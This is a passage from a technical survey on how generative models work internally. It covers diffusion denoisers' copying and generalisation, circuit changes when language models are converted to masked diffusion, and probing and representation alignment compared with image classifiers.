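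In one example, patches 7 pixels wide removed noise best. Patches 15 pixels wide restored a training image perfectly but did badly on a new one, and patches 5 pixels wide did badly on both. The theory also predicts that the critical width grows in proportion to s√(ln N) in many cases, so training on a hundred times as many images as CIFAR-10's 50,000 would allow patches only about a fifth wider.

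For natural images, this critical size is close to the distance over which pixel correlations help with denoising. The dispute is therefore hard to settle on ordinary photographs, because a network would use patches of about the same size whether it had learned the useful correlations or been prevented from copying.

Lukoianov and colleagues seem to be right about the shape of the dependence maps, since the "W" and the faces are difficult to explain by convolution. But data statistics cannot fully explain why networks make new images, because the ideal denoiser is also computed entirely from the data, and it copies. The Wiener filter avoids copying because it must be linear, and that restriction is placed on the denoiser rather than found in the photographs. Something about the network or its training has to play a similar role. In a revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues still deny that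 convolution causes locality, but add that architecture affects image quality and that its main role is to capture the locality in the data.

Imperfect training may also prevent copying. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) used a two-dimensional toy model in which they could control the denoiser's error. The ideal denoiser pulled samples sharply towards individual training points, and adding error smoothed this pull and suppressed exact copies. In real diffusion models, they found that training gradually opens a gap between performance on training images and on new ones at intermediate noise levels. With longer training and larger models, the estimates made during generation also became relatively closer to the training data. Marion and Wu consider it unclear how limited capacity, the training process and the architecture interact, and suggest studying what a model learns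 before it starts to memorise.

### New combinations of attributes

A mosaic recombines patches, but people also expect a text-to-image model to combine attributes that never occurred together in training, such as the colour blue and the shape of a strawberry. The patch formulas explain little about this ability because none of them takes a prompt as input. Researchers have studied it on synthetic images, where they control which combinations the model has seen.

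Okawa and Lubana (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained conditional diffusion models on such images and tested them on combinations outside the training data. The ability to produce a new combination appeared suddenly, because it depends on the product of the success rates for its parts. If a model gets shape, colour and size right independently, each half the time, all three will be right in 12.5 per cent of images. If each success rate rises steadily to 90 per cent, the combined rate rises to 73 per cent. Part of the apparent jump therefore comes from counting only complete successes. The structure of the data determined the order in which the model learned concepts and combinations. New combinations of rare concepts took much more training than images like those in the training set.

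Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, suggest that a model can have such an ability before prompts can bring it out. They tracked models during training in a space with one axis per concept, such as colour or size, and saw their paths turn suddenly at certain points. After those turns, intervening on a model's internal representations could change the concept in the image, but ordinary prompts still could not. They showed this only on toy datasets and proposed it as a hypothesis for larger models. FLUX.1's white stop signs may be a related case in a fully trained model, since suppressing a few features produced a colour that the prompt alone often did not. If so, testing a generator only with prompts will underestimate its ability to combine concepts.

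## Is it the training objective or the kind of data that shapes the circuits?

GPT-2 and FLUX.1 differ in training data, architecture and training objective, and any of the three could affect their circuits. Text diffusion models help to separate these influences because they are transformers trained on text, like GPT-2, but generate text by a form of denoising.

### Blanks instead of noise

The usual kind, a masked diffusion language model, uses blanks where an image model uses noise. For each training text, the procedure draws a mask rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, and training minimises

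(1/t) · Σ −ln p(xᵢ | visible tokens),

where the sum runs over the hidden positions.

For example, random masking at t = 0.4 might hide the second and fifth words of "The dog chased the ball", leaving "The ___ chased the ___". If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "ball" 0.2, the loss is (0.69 + 1.61)/0.4, or about 5.8.

Generation starts with five blanks. At each step the network predicts a word for every blank, keeps some of its predictions and blanks out the rest. It might keep "The" and "the" at the first step, add "chased" at the second, and fill in "dog" and "ball" together at the third. That takes three steps instead of five, but the model chooses the last two words independently, so it could put "dog" in both places.

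*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, a 2025 comparison of the two objectives, describes left-to-right prediction as one of the many orders that a masked model learns. The architectures also differ slightly, because each position in GPT-2 attends only to earlier positions, while a masked model attends in both directions.

### What changes when a language model is converted

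Training a large masked model from scratch is expensive, so developers often take an autoregressive model and continue training it to fill in blanks. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such models with the autoregressive models they came from, Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B with LLaMA-2-7B.

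They used four tasks. The model needs only the preceding words for the indirect-object task and for "greater-than", where it has to give a later year than the one in the prompt. The other two tasks depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 6 × (8 − 4) = 24, and in infilling it has to supply a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

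For each task, the team chose 500 examples that both models in a pair solved. They ran each example alongside a corrupted version and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in the answer. They kept the 1,000 strongest connections in each model and calculated the overlap by dividing the number of shared connections by the number of distinct connections in the two sets. An overlap of 0.193 means that the models shared about 324 of their 1,000 connections, and 0.008 means about 16. The team also calculated the average layer of the important components, weighted by their contribution.

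| Task | Models | Overlap | Average layer, original → converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
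| Infilling | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the old pathways when a task needs only the preceding words, and reorganises them when it needs the whole sequence. The layer figures support this better than the overlaps do, because Dream kept more of its connections for infilling than for the indirect-object task, and DiffuLLaMA kept few for any task. The overlap also depends heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts. Swapping the names in a different way gave an overlap of 0.390 for the indirect-object task, far above either figure in the table.

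The infilling result is also less secure, because it changes with the number of denoising steps. The average layer in the converted model was 3.8 in the main result, which used three steps, but about 10.6 with either two or four. At 10.6, the shift would be only three layers, which is smaller than the one for greater-than. Countdown is therefore the only clear case of a large reorganisation.

In ablation tests on the indirect-object task, removing the connections that both models shared cut accuracy to 28.1 per cent, while removing the same number of unshared ones left it at 92.4 per cent. On Countdown, switching off the most important components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model cut accuracy from 91.2 to 35.2 per cent, while switching off random or later components left it at 89.4 per cent. But the Countdown test covered only the diffusion model, and if the same layers matter as much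 in the original model, the computation may not have moved.

Conversion also biases the comparison towards similarity. It starts from an exact copy of the original, so the overlap begins at 1 and falls only as the new training changes the network. A preserved circuit may be left over from the original, so it is weak evidence of what masked training would produce from scratch. Reorganisation is better evidence because it happened despite the starting point. But the new training used different data too, and Kong and colleagues do not attribute the changes to the objective alone. Continuing to train Qwen2.5 on Dream's data with its original objective would show how much of the overlap disappears without a change of objective.

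*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this bias by comparing Qwen2.5 and Dream with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model trained from scratch. LLaDA's first 13 layers hardly changed the direction of the activations, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 from one layer to the next. Dream had no such plateau and closely followed Qwen2.5. LLaDA kept 94 per cent of its score on school maths problems when the team skipped six of its 32 layers, whereas Qwen2.5 kept 42 per cent when they skipped four of its 28. LLaDA's training data and design also differ from Qwen2.5's, so the diffusion objective may not have caused the plateau.

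### Models trained from scratch

LLaDA was trained from scratch, so it can be used to test whether a mechanism found in ordinary language models also arises under masked training. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to factual recall in LLaDA, Dream and two autoregressive models. In all four, recall depended on an early site, mainly in the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, and a late one, mainly in the attention layers at the position of the answer. The early site had a weaker effect in the diffusion models, which suggests that they spread recall over more components. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same sequence in LLaDA and Dream, where the subject mattered in the early layers and the blank mattered only in the last few. Where a transformer looks up a fact therefore doesn't seem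 to depend much on whether it was trained to predict the next token or to fill in blanks.

The best-controlled comparison is much smaller. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained autoregressive and masked diffusion transformers from scratch on the same web text. Both types had the same size and training recipe, with one to three attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The researchers tested them on induction, which means copying the token that followed the same context elsewhere in the text. Each test sequence was 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so the networks could do well only by copying. The score is how much the repeat raises the log-probability of the correct token, in nats.

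Both kinds of network needed at least two layers to learn induction, and both learned it abruptly during training. With two layers, the diffusion networks copied about as well from earlier text (4.13 nats) as from later text (4.07). When only the nearby words to the left of the blank were visible, they did worse than the autoregressive networks, scoring 2.23 compared with 3.46. They scored 4.39 when the nearby words on both sides were visible, so their advantage came from the extra context.

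An ordinary induction head uses the current token to find the place to copy from. This doesn't work for a blank, because every blank has the same vector. In the diffusion networks, one head in the first layer instead copies information about the left neighbour into the blank, and another does the same for the right neighbour. Heads in the second layer then attend to a position with matching neighbours and copy its token.

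In one two-layer network with a score of 3.59, ablating either of the main first-layer heads lowered the score by about 2.1 nats. Catruna and Radoi also wrote prompts in which the left neighbour implied one answer and the right neighbour another. The network gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and removing one head shifted the prediction towards the other head's answer.

The diffusion networks also learned to estimate how much of the text was masked, although they did not receive this number as an input. Image denoisers usually do receive the equivalent, the noise level. A linear probe could predict the masked fraction from the activations at a single position after the first layer, with an R² of 0.82 to 0.91. Copying the component along the probe's direction from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one made the network's prediction less certain. On average, this reproduced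 about 40 per cent of the difference between the runs, while a random direction had little effect.

The networks were the same size and used the same data, so these differences must come from masked training or the two-way attention that accompanies it. The experiment can't separate the two, and a larger model with feed-forward layers might solve the task differently.

### Features while the blanks fill in

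In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied features in the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA and compared them with features in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features each at six layers of every model. For the diffusion models, they trained one set on activations at the blanks and another on those at the visible tokens.

To test the autoencoders, the team replaced a layer's activations with the reconstruction and measured how the model's loss changed. The loss typically rose in the ordinary language models. In the diffusion models, it could fall when the layer was an early one, especially if the autoencoder used few features at a time, while a very sparse reconstruction of a deep layer raised it. A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so when the loss fell, the autoencoder must have altered the computation in a way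 that happened to help. The redundancy of LLaDA's early layers can't fully explain this, because Dream shows the same effect without LLaDA's plateau.

To test steering, Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations and scored the resulting text. The score is the gain in the intended concept plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Dream's best scores were higher than Qwen2.5's in the deep layers, at 0.24 against 0.15 at layer 23 and 0.38 against −0.02 at layer 27. At layer 14, Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher, with 0.14 against 0.11.

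The advantage may partly come from adding the feature more times. In Dream, the team added it at every position in all 30 denoising steps, whereas an ordinary language model processes each position once. Repetitive text also tends to have low perplexity, so a text that merely repeats the concept could score well.

The order in which Dream filled in words affected both its accuracy and its features. On 800 school maths problems, with one token per step, Dream got 8 per cent right when it filled the blanks in random order, and 56 or 59 per cent right when it started with the blanks it was most confident about, depending on the measure of confidence. With random order, the strongest features at each position changed little from step to step. With the confidence-based orders, the features at the blanks changed more at first and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing even after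 Dream had chosen the word.

Such late changes can't happen in GPT-2, where adding a new word doesn't change the activations at earlier positions. It is unclear whether these changes help Dream solve the problems. The comparison covers only three orders, and a random order also produces worse text, which could itself affect the features.

A model that can fill in words in any order may still work mostly from left to right. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) found that LLaDA does this, with reversals of only one or two tokens, while Dream is more flexible. The paper attributes this partly to LLaDA's rule of keeping the most confident predictions, since the easiest word to predict is usually the one after the text already in place. If so, the structure of language restores much of the order that the objective removed. Inherited weights don't explain LLaDA's left-to-right order, because Dream is the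 model that started out autoregressive.

### Music, proteins and video

The opposite comparison keeps the task of removing noise but changes the kind of data the model generates. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, looked for the layers that control musical concepts in three text-to-music models. They patched one cross-attention layer at a time with the keys and values from a contrasting prompt, such as one asking for a male voice instead of a female one, and scored the music with models that compare audio with text. They used up to 256 prompts per concept and eight seeds per prompt.

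A few neighbouring layers had most of the effect: two of 24 in Ace-Step, three in Stable Audio Open and seven of 64 in AudioLDM2, which uses a U-Net. The same layers affected voices, tempo, mood, instruments and genre. In SDXL, by contrast, Basu and colleagues found that style and objects depended on different groups of layers. The music researchers selected layers by their average effect over all concepts, which favours shared layers, but steering only those layers also worked better than steering throughout the network.

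Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues (2025), in *FoldSAE*, studied RFdiffusion, which designs protein backbones by removing noise from the positions and orientations of their amino acids. When they bypassed one of its 36 blocks, the model could no longer produce alpha-helices, a common spiral structure. They trained a sparse autoencoder on that block and identified features that predicted helices and others that predicted their absence. Strengthening the first group while weakening the second steadily raised the proportion of helices. Stronger interventions eventually made the structures collapse, much as strong steering damages pictures. The effect was easier to measure than in pictures, because helices are defined geometrically and a standard program can identify them.

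Video models settle broad structure early, as image models do. In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the attention map for "basketball" while Wan2.1 generated a video of a bouncing ball. At first the map showed several candidate positions for the ball in each frame, but by about the fifth of 50 steps one dominated. Ablating a small group of cross-attention heads made the ball's path collapse. Ablating other heads with equally clear maps of the path barely changed it.

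Li and colleagues traced some of the impossible motion to the architecture rather than the objective or the data. The model's position encoding makes each part of a frame attend mostly to the same place in other frames, so a ball that settles in mid-air in one frame can stay there in the next. Weakening this effect during the first five steps raised a score for physical plausibility from 29 to 40 per cent.

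Other evidence on video is weaker. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026) tracked the attention heads that link frames in nine training runs of Open-Sora models. In most runs, between 4 and 13 per cent of these heads came to focus sharply on particular frames, often the same frame or its neighbours. But the planned ablation did not show that these heads affected video quality.

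### How far the causes can be separated

The evidence is stronger for an effect of the objective than for an effect of the data, because Catruna and Radoi changed the objective while keeping the data fixed. Masked training with two-way attention explains why their networks copy from both sides and estimate how much of the text is hidden. It probably also contributes to the early shift on Countdown, though the converted models were trained on new data as well.

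Two-step copying and the early lookup of facts appear under both objectives. They could come from the structure of text or from the transformer architecture, and these experiments can't show which. The best sign that the data itself matters is the contrast between music and image generators, since both learn to remove noise and often have similar architectures. But the studies differed in the concepts they tested and the methods they used, which may account for part of that contrast.

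## How does the inside of a generator differ from the inside of a classifier?

A classifier only has to produce a label. Choosing among 1,000 equally common labels takes ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats of information, so a classifier could discard everything else in a photograph. A generator has to output a whole image, including details such as the position of each whisker on a cat, so it must either preserve those details from its input or create them.

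A classifier can discard anything that doesn't affect the label, such as the background or the position of a dog. If it does, its later layers should be invariant to these details. A generator has to produce them, so its last layers should be sensitive to them all. The order of abstraction should differ too. A classifier goes from pixels to a label, a GAN from a short code to pixels, and a denoiser from a noisy picture to an output of the same size. Class information should therefore be easiest to read near the end of a classifier but somewhere in the middle of a denoiser.

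These differences are typical but not logically necessary. A classifier can keep detail it doesn't need without classifying worse, and a denoiser could carry the class to its last layer along with the detail.

### What classifiers throw away

Classifiers discard detail, but less than they could. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) tested networks on handwritten digits partly hidden by clutter. Limiting the information in a network's weights reduced the information its activations held about the clutter, but not about the digit. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) reconstructed input images from each layer of a classifier. Reconstructions from deeper layers were blurrier, but even the logits preserved a digit's style and orientation.

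*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) went further with a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network. Reconstructions from its logits could pass for the original photographs at a quick glance. But the reconstruction network was based on BigGAN, which has learned what photographs look like and can fill in plausible detail, so the pictures probably include detail that the logits don't contain.

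Researchers also study invariance by constructing metamers, images that produce nearly the same activations as a given photograph. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), metamers for early layers were recognisable, but those for the deeper layers of single networks often were not, which means those layers respond similarly to images that look very different to a person.

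Generators, like classifiers, have invariances. A GAN's later layers can cancel a door inserted into the sky, a VAE stops using latents that add more to the KL penalty than they remove from the reconstruction error, and a denoiser has to detect the same face under different random noise. But a generator can't discard detail all the way to its output, because the output has to contain it.

### Where class information peaks

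In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) looked for class information in four image generators. They added noise to photographs of cats and dogs, ran the denoiser once with an empty prompt, and trained a small classifier to name the breed from one layer's activations. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent at two noise levels, where 0 is a clean image and 1,000 is pure noise. DiT here is the original diffusion transformer, which gave the design its name.

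| Model | Layer | Noise 25 | Noise 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Middle of the U-Net | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Second expanding block | 88.6 | 86.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Middle of the U-Net | 56.8 | 56.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Second expanding block | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepFloyd (works on pixels) | Middle of the U-Net | 61.2 | 54.1 |
| DeepFloyd (works on pixels) | Second expanding block | 84.1 | 76.1 |
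| DiT | Block 10 | 87.5 | 80.9 |
| DiT | Block 14 | 88.6 | 83.0 |

In the U-Nets, breeds were easier to identify from the second expanding block than from the narrow middle layer, where researchers had first looked for meaningful directions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy dropped sharply in the next block. The comparison between layers is more informative than the individual accuracies, because the added classifier has about 40 million parameters and could do some of the recognition itself.

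Kim and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on these layers and measured how consistently each feature responded to one class. The second expanding block again did best for breeds. The middle layer did best for Caltech-101, a dataset of more distinct objects such as elephants and sailing ships. They attribute this to the layer's coarse shape information. But their measure is the standard deviation of the class numbers of the ten pictures that most activate a feature, so it depends on how the dataset numbers its classes. With 37 breeds, ten random pictures would score about 10, and the two layers scored 8.6 and 9.5, not far from chance. The trained classifiers are better evidence, and the expanding block did best with them on Caltech-101 too, though by a smaller margin.

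The top three principal components of Stable Diffusion 1.5's activations outlined objects, while DiT's did not. Kim and colleagues conclude that DiT's activations contain less spatial information. But their test covers only those three components, and ConceptAttention gets sharp maps of objects from FLUX, which is also a diffusion transformer.

Other diffusion transformers have a similar peak. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, trained linear probes on the 28-layer SiT-XL. Accuracy was highest at layer 20 and then fell quickly. *Diff-Feat* (2025) found that the best layer for classification moves deeper as networks get deeper, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In two 13-layer networks, the best layer was the ninth or tenth. *LayerSync* (2025) divides SiT's blocks into an early group for local features, a middle group for global features and a final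 group that acts as a decoder.

Vision transformers that only analyse images have no such decoder. In *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026), probe accuracy was poor in the early blocks of a vision transformer and much higher in the late ones, rising most steeply after about the tenth block. This matches the earlier finding that a classifier's object units are most common in its last convolutional layers, while a GAN's appear earlier, between the layers that handle layout and those that handle surface detail.

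### Lost or covered up?

A lower probe score late in a denoiser doesn't prove that the class information is gone. Meng, Huang and colleagues argue in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) that the last layers mostly obscure it by adding the quantity the network has to output.

Suppose the activations for two pictures of cats consist only of the same "cat" component, of length 1. A later layer then adds a different component of length 3 to each, and these are orthogonal to each other and to the "cat" component. The cosine similarity between the two activations drops from 1 to 0.1, but the "cat" component is still there, and a probe that has learned its direction can find it.

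The team trained separate diffusion transformers to predict the noise ε, the clean image x₀ or a mixture such as ε − x₀. They tested each layer by using the similarity of its activations to match corresponding points in different pictures, such as the same part of two animals. Performance rose and then fell with depth. Adding one trainable layer to the test improved the results most in the late layers, as one would expect if the information was hidden there rather than lost.

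Performance also began to rise later when the target was a mixture of noise and image than when it was either alone. Meng and colleagues suggest that early layers first separate the two and store them for later use. When they switched off the feed-forward layers' contributions in this early phase, the denoising error rose from 0.385 to 0.418, but point matching improved. The stored information evidently helped the network produce its output but interfered with matching.

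The covering up of information can't fully explain the decline, because Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and the probes still did worse in layers near the end. Meng and colleagues accept that the information may also become finer-grained. They tested only DiT and SiT transformers, not large text-to-image models.

*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives more direct evidence that what a network generates affects how much class information its late layers keep. At 50 per cent noise, a linear probe at the last point measured picked the right class out of 1,000 only 4.56 per cent of the time in a network that generated pixels, but 81.07 per cent of the time in one that generated DINO features, which are vectors from an image encoder. Part of this gap must come from the input, since noisy DINO features already contain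 a lot of information about the class. The result still shows that a generator's late layers can keep class information when their output contains it.

### The effect of the noise level

A classifier processes a photograph once, whereas a denoiser can process the same picture at any noise level. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) measured how little a diffusion model's activations change when a picture is altered, relative to how much they vary otherwise. This relative invariance was strongest at intermediate noise levels. With little noise, the activations depended on details that the alterations changed, and with heavy noise they reflected mostly the noise.

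The best noise level also depends on the task. In Kim and colleagues' tests, little noise was best for identifying breeds and aircraft models, where fine detail matters, and an intermediate level was best for Caltech-101.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) examined when the class becomes fixed during generation. It added noise to ImageNet photographs, used a diffusion model to remove it, and compared the results with the originals using the layers of ConvNeXt, an image classifier. As the amount of noise increased, the early-layer features changed smoothly, but the similarity of the logits dropped sharply around the halfway point, where the class changed. A picture at that stage can keep some of its local features and still become a different object. This fits the finding that the prompt's direct influence on FLUX.1's features fades early in generation, although the experiment doesn't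 show which layers of the denoiser determine the class.

### Borrowing features from an image encoder

Yu and colleagues also compared SiT with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. They measured alignment by checking whether two networks represent the same pictures as most alike. SiT's alignment with DINOv2 was higher than that of MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, but lower than that of MoCo v3, another encoder trained without labels. SiT's alignment increased with model size and training time but was still weak after 7 million iterations.

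They then imposed it. Their method, REPA, adds a term to the denoising loss:

L = L_denoise − λ · (1/N) Σₙ cos(yₙ, g(hₙ)),

where yₙ is DINOv2's vector for patch n of the clean image, hₙ is the denoiser's activation for the same patch of the noisy image, g is a small trainable network and λ sets the weight. After 400,000 iterations, SiT-XL reached an FID of 7.9, compared with 17.2 without REPA. Ordinary training took 7 million iterations to reach 8.3, so REPA was about 17.5 times faster.

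The most useful layer to align differed from the one that gave the best class information. Aligning layer 8 of the 24 layers in SiT-L gave an FID of 10.0 and a probe accuracy of 68.1 per cent. Aligning layer 16 raised the accuracy to 71.1 per cent but worsened the FID to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that early alignment leaves the remaining layers free to model detail. Meng and colleagues moved the aligned layer from 13 to 9 during training to track where semantic information began to form. This gave an FID of 11.43, better than any fixed layer they tried, while the reverse schedule gave 12.33.

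Yu and colleagues credited REPA's success to how well the encoder represents what a picture shows. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 27 encoders in *What matters for Representation Alignment*. An encoder's accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures hardly predicted the FID it produced (the absolute correlation was 0.26). Measures of spatial structure, such as how much more alike nearby patches are than distant ones, had correlations of about 0.85 or more. One encoder with 82.8 per cent accuracy led to an FID of 32.3, while a version tuned for spatial tasks, with only 53.1 per cent accuracy, led to about 21. Even SIFT and HOG, which are hand-designed descriptions of local edges, helped somewhat.

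Singh and colleagues also added DINOv2's summary of the whole image to every patch. Classification accuracy rose from 70.7 to 78.5 per cent, but the FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Adding the summary also made the patches more alike, so the result doesn't show that information about the whole image is itself harmful. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) gave the denoiser that information in a separate token and used alignment mainly to teach differences within the image. It matched REPA's published FID in a twentieth of the iterations and ordinary SiT's in a seventieth. Information about the whole image evidently helps, provided it doesn't blur the differences between patches.

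Another follow-up, *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026), aligned the structure among patches and reached an FID of 7.17 after 400,000 iterations, compared with 7.52 for Singh and colleagues' improved method. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), REPA-E, which also uses the alignment loss to train the image-compressing autoencoder, is 17 times faster than REPA.

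But the benefit of alignment doesn't last. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) compared the weight changes that reduce the alignment loss with those that reduce the denoising loss. The two agreed for the first 200,000 iterations but opposed each other after about 400,000, so the paper recommends stopping alignment early. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) attributes the conflict to detail that the generator eventually has to learn but the encoder compresses or ignores. The conflict seems to slow progress more than reverse it, since Yu and colleagues' model kept improving with REPA and reached an FID of 5.9 after 4 million iterations.

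### Using a denoiser as a classifier

A text-to-image model can classify a picture without any further training. By Bayes' rule, if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label c for image x is the one with the highest p(x|c). A diffusion model can't compute p(x|c) exactly, but its denoising error gives a bound on it. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, therefore choose

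ĉ = argmin over c of E‖ε − ε̂(x_t, c)‖²,

where x_t is the image with noise ε added, ε̂ is the denoiser's prediction when c is the prompt, and E averages over noise levels and samples of noise. If "Great Pyrenees" helps the model predict the noise on a photograph of a dog better than "Samoyed" does, the answer is "Great Pyrenees".

Every label needs the same noise samples, because the error varies much more between noise samples than between labels. Interventions need matched seeds for the same reason.

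With DiT, the method classified 79.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. It is very slow. Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds to choose among 1,000 labels for one picture. When the method used a single noise level on the pet photographs, a level near the middle of the range worked best. With little noise, the model can probably work out the added noise from the picture whatever the prompt, and with heavy noise the breed is no longer visible.

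*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used this approach to compare generators with ordinary classifiers and people. One test used pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a bottle with the texture of a bear. Shape bias is the share of shape answers (here, "bottle") among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Most classifiers favour texture, while people choose shape 96 per cent of the time. The table also gives accuracy on 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures, and agreement with people about which pictures are hard, measured by Cohen's kappa. Parti is an autoregressive image generator, and ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters.

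| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Agreement with human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

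Imagen's errors were the most like people's, although people agreed with each other considerably more than Imagen agreed with them. Stable Diffusion did no better than ViT-22B on this measure, and Parti did worse, so similarity to human errors isn't a general property of generators.

The last row of the table suggests that noise contributes to the shape bias. Noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines, and adding it to the pictures raised the shape bias of ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional classifier, from 21 to 78 per cent. A network can therefore prefer shape without generating anything. But noise can't be the only cause, because Parti doesn't work by denoising and scored 92 per cent. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in training data, size and text encoder. CLIP's score also varied by 23 points depending on the number of prompts.

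*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) ties its explanation more closely to the difference in tasks. A classifier can succeed in training by recognising cows from the grass behind them, but a generator also has to model the cow. In the paper's tests on images and text, generative classifiers consistently performed better than discriminative ones when the test data differed from the training data. The tests measured only the models' answers, so they don't show which internal components produce them.

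### What the two kinds of network share

Despite these differences, many units have close counterparts in the other kind of network. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) ran generated pictures through classifiers and image encoders and looked for units whose activity matched that of units inside the GAN. A pair counted if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. The search typically found about 50 shared concepts, including heads, hands, outlines and shading. The team then adjusted a cat generator's latent code until its units matched those of a network processing a picture of a dog, and the generated cat took on the dog's pose.

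In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with one-step diffusion transformers and three families of image encoders. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many neurons therefore has about three to five times as many matches, and the share of its neurons that have a match falls by half or more. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

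Dravid and colleagues found the same range of exponents when they compared language models with each other, so the shrinking share is weak evidence that large generators and encoders diverge in a way specific to generation.

Both kinds of network also have attention heads with recognisable roles. In a small diffusion transformer, one head marks where an object should go. In a vision transformer, changing one head switched the label from tabby cat to Border collie. Such specialisation is far from universal. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) turned the outputs of heads in CLIP's image encoder into pictures. A few heads in late layers gave meaningful pictures, such as one resembling a snake, but many components gave pictures that looked alike and had little to do with the input. Features can also be steered in both kinds of network, which changes the label in a classifier and the picture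 in a generator.

A generator and a classifier that share units may still arrange them differently, since the matching methods pair units from any layers. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* transferred activations from one generated image to another, one layer at a time, and found that different layers controlled different aspects of the result. The paper argues that similar components can be organised in fundamentally different ways, and so disputes the hypothesis that large models converge on the same representation of the world.

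The table lists the main differences and the kind of evidence behind each.

| | Classifier | Generator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of layers | Edges come first, and class information is clearest near the end | GANs go from layout to objects to surface detail. In denoisers, class information peaks between the middle and about three-quarters of the way through | Shown by experiment |
| Information kept | Detail fades with depth, but much of it can survive | The last layers must provide all the detail in the output | Shown by experiment for classifiers, inferred for generators |
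| Role of time | One pass | One pass in GANs and VAEs. Diffusion models settle layout and class before fine detail | Shown by experiment |
| Role of noise | Usually none, but adding it increases shape bias | Provides variety in GANs and VAEs, and hides fine detail from denoisers | Effect on a classifier's shape bias shown by experiment, same cause in generators inferred |
| Means of measurement | Label scores | Segmentation models, vision-language models or human labels | Need for outside tools inferred from the form of the output, their errors shown by experiment |
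| Connections between matching units | Circuits traced for a few objects, such as cars | Circuits traced for the positions of simple shapes | Untested for the same object in both |
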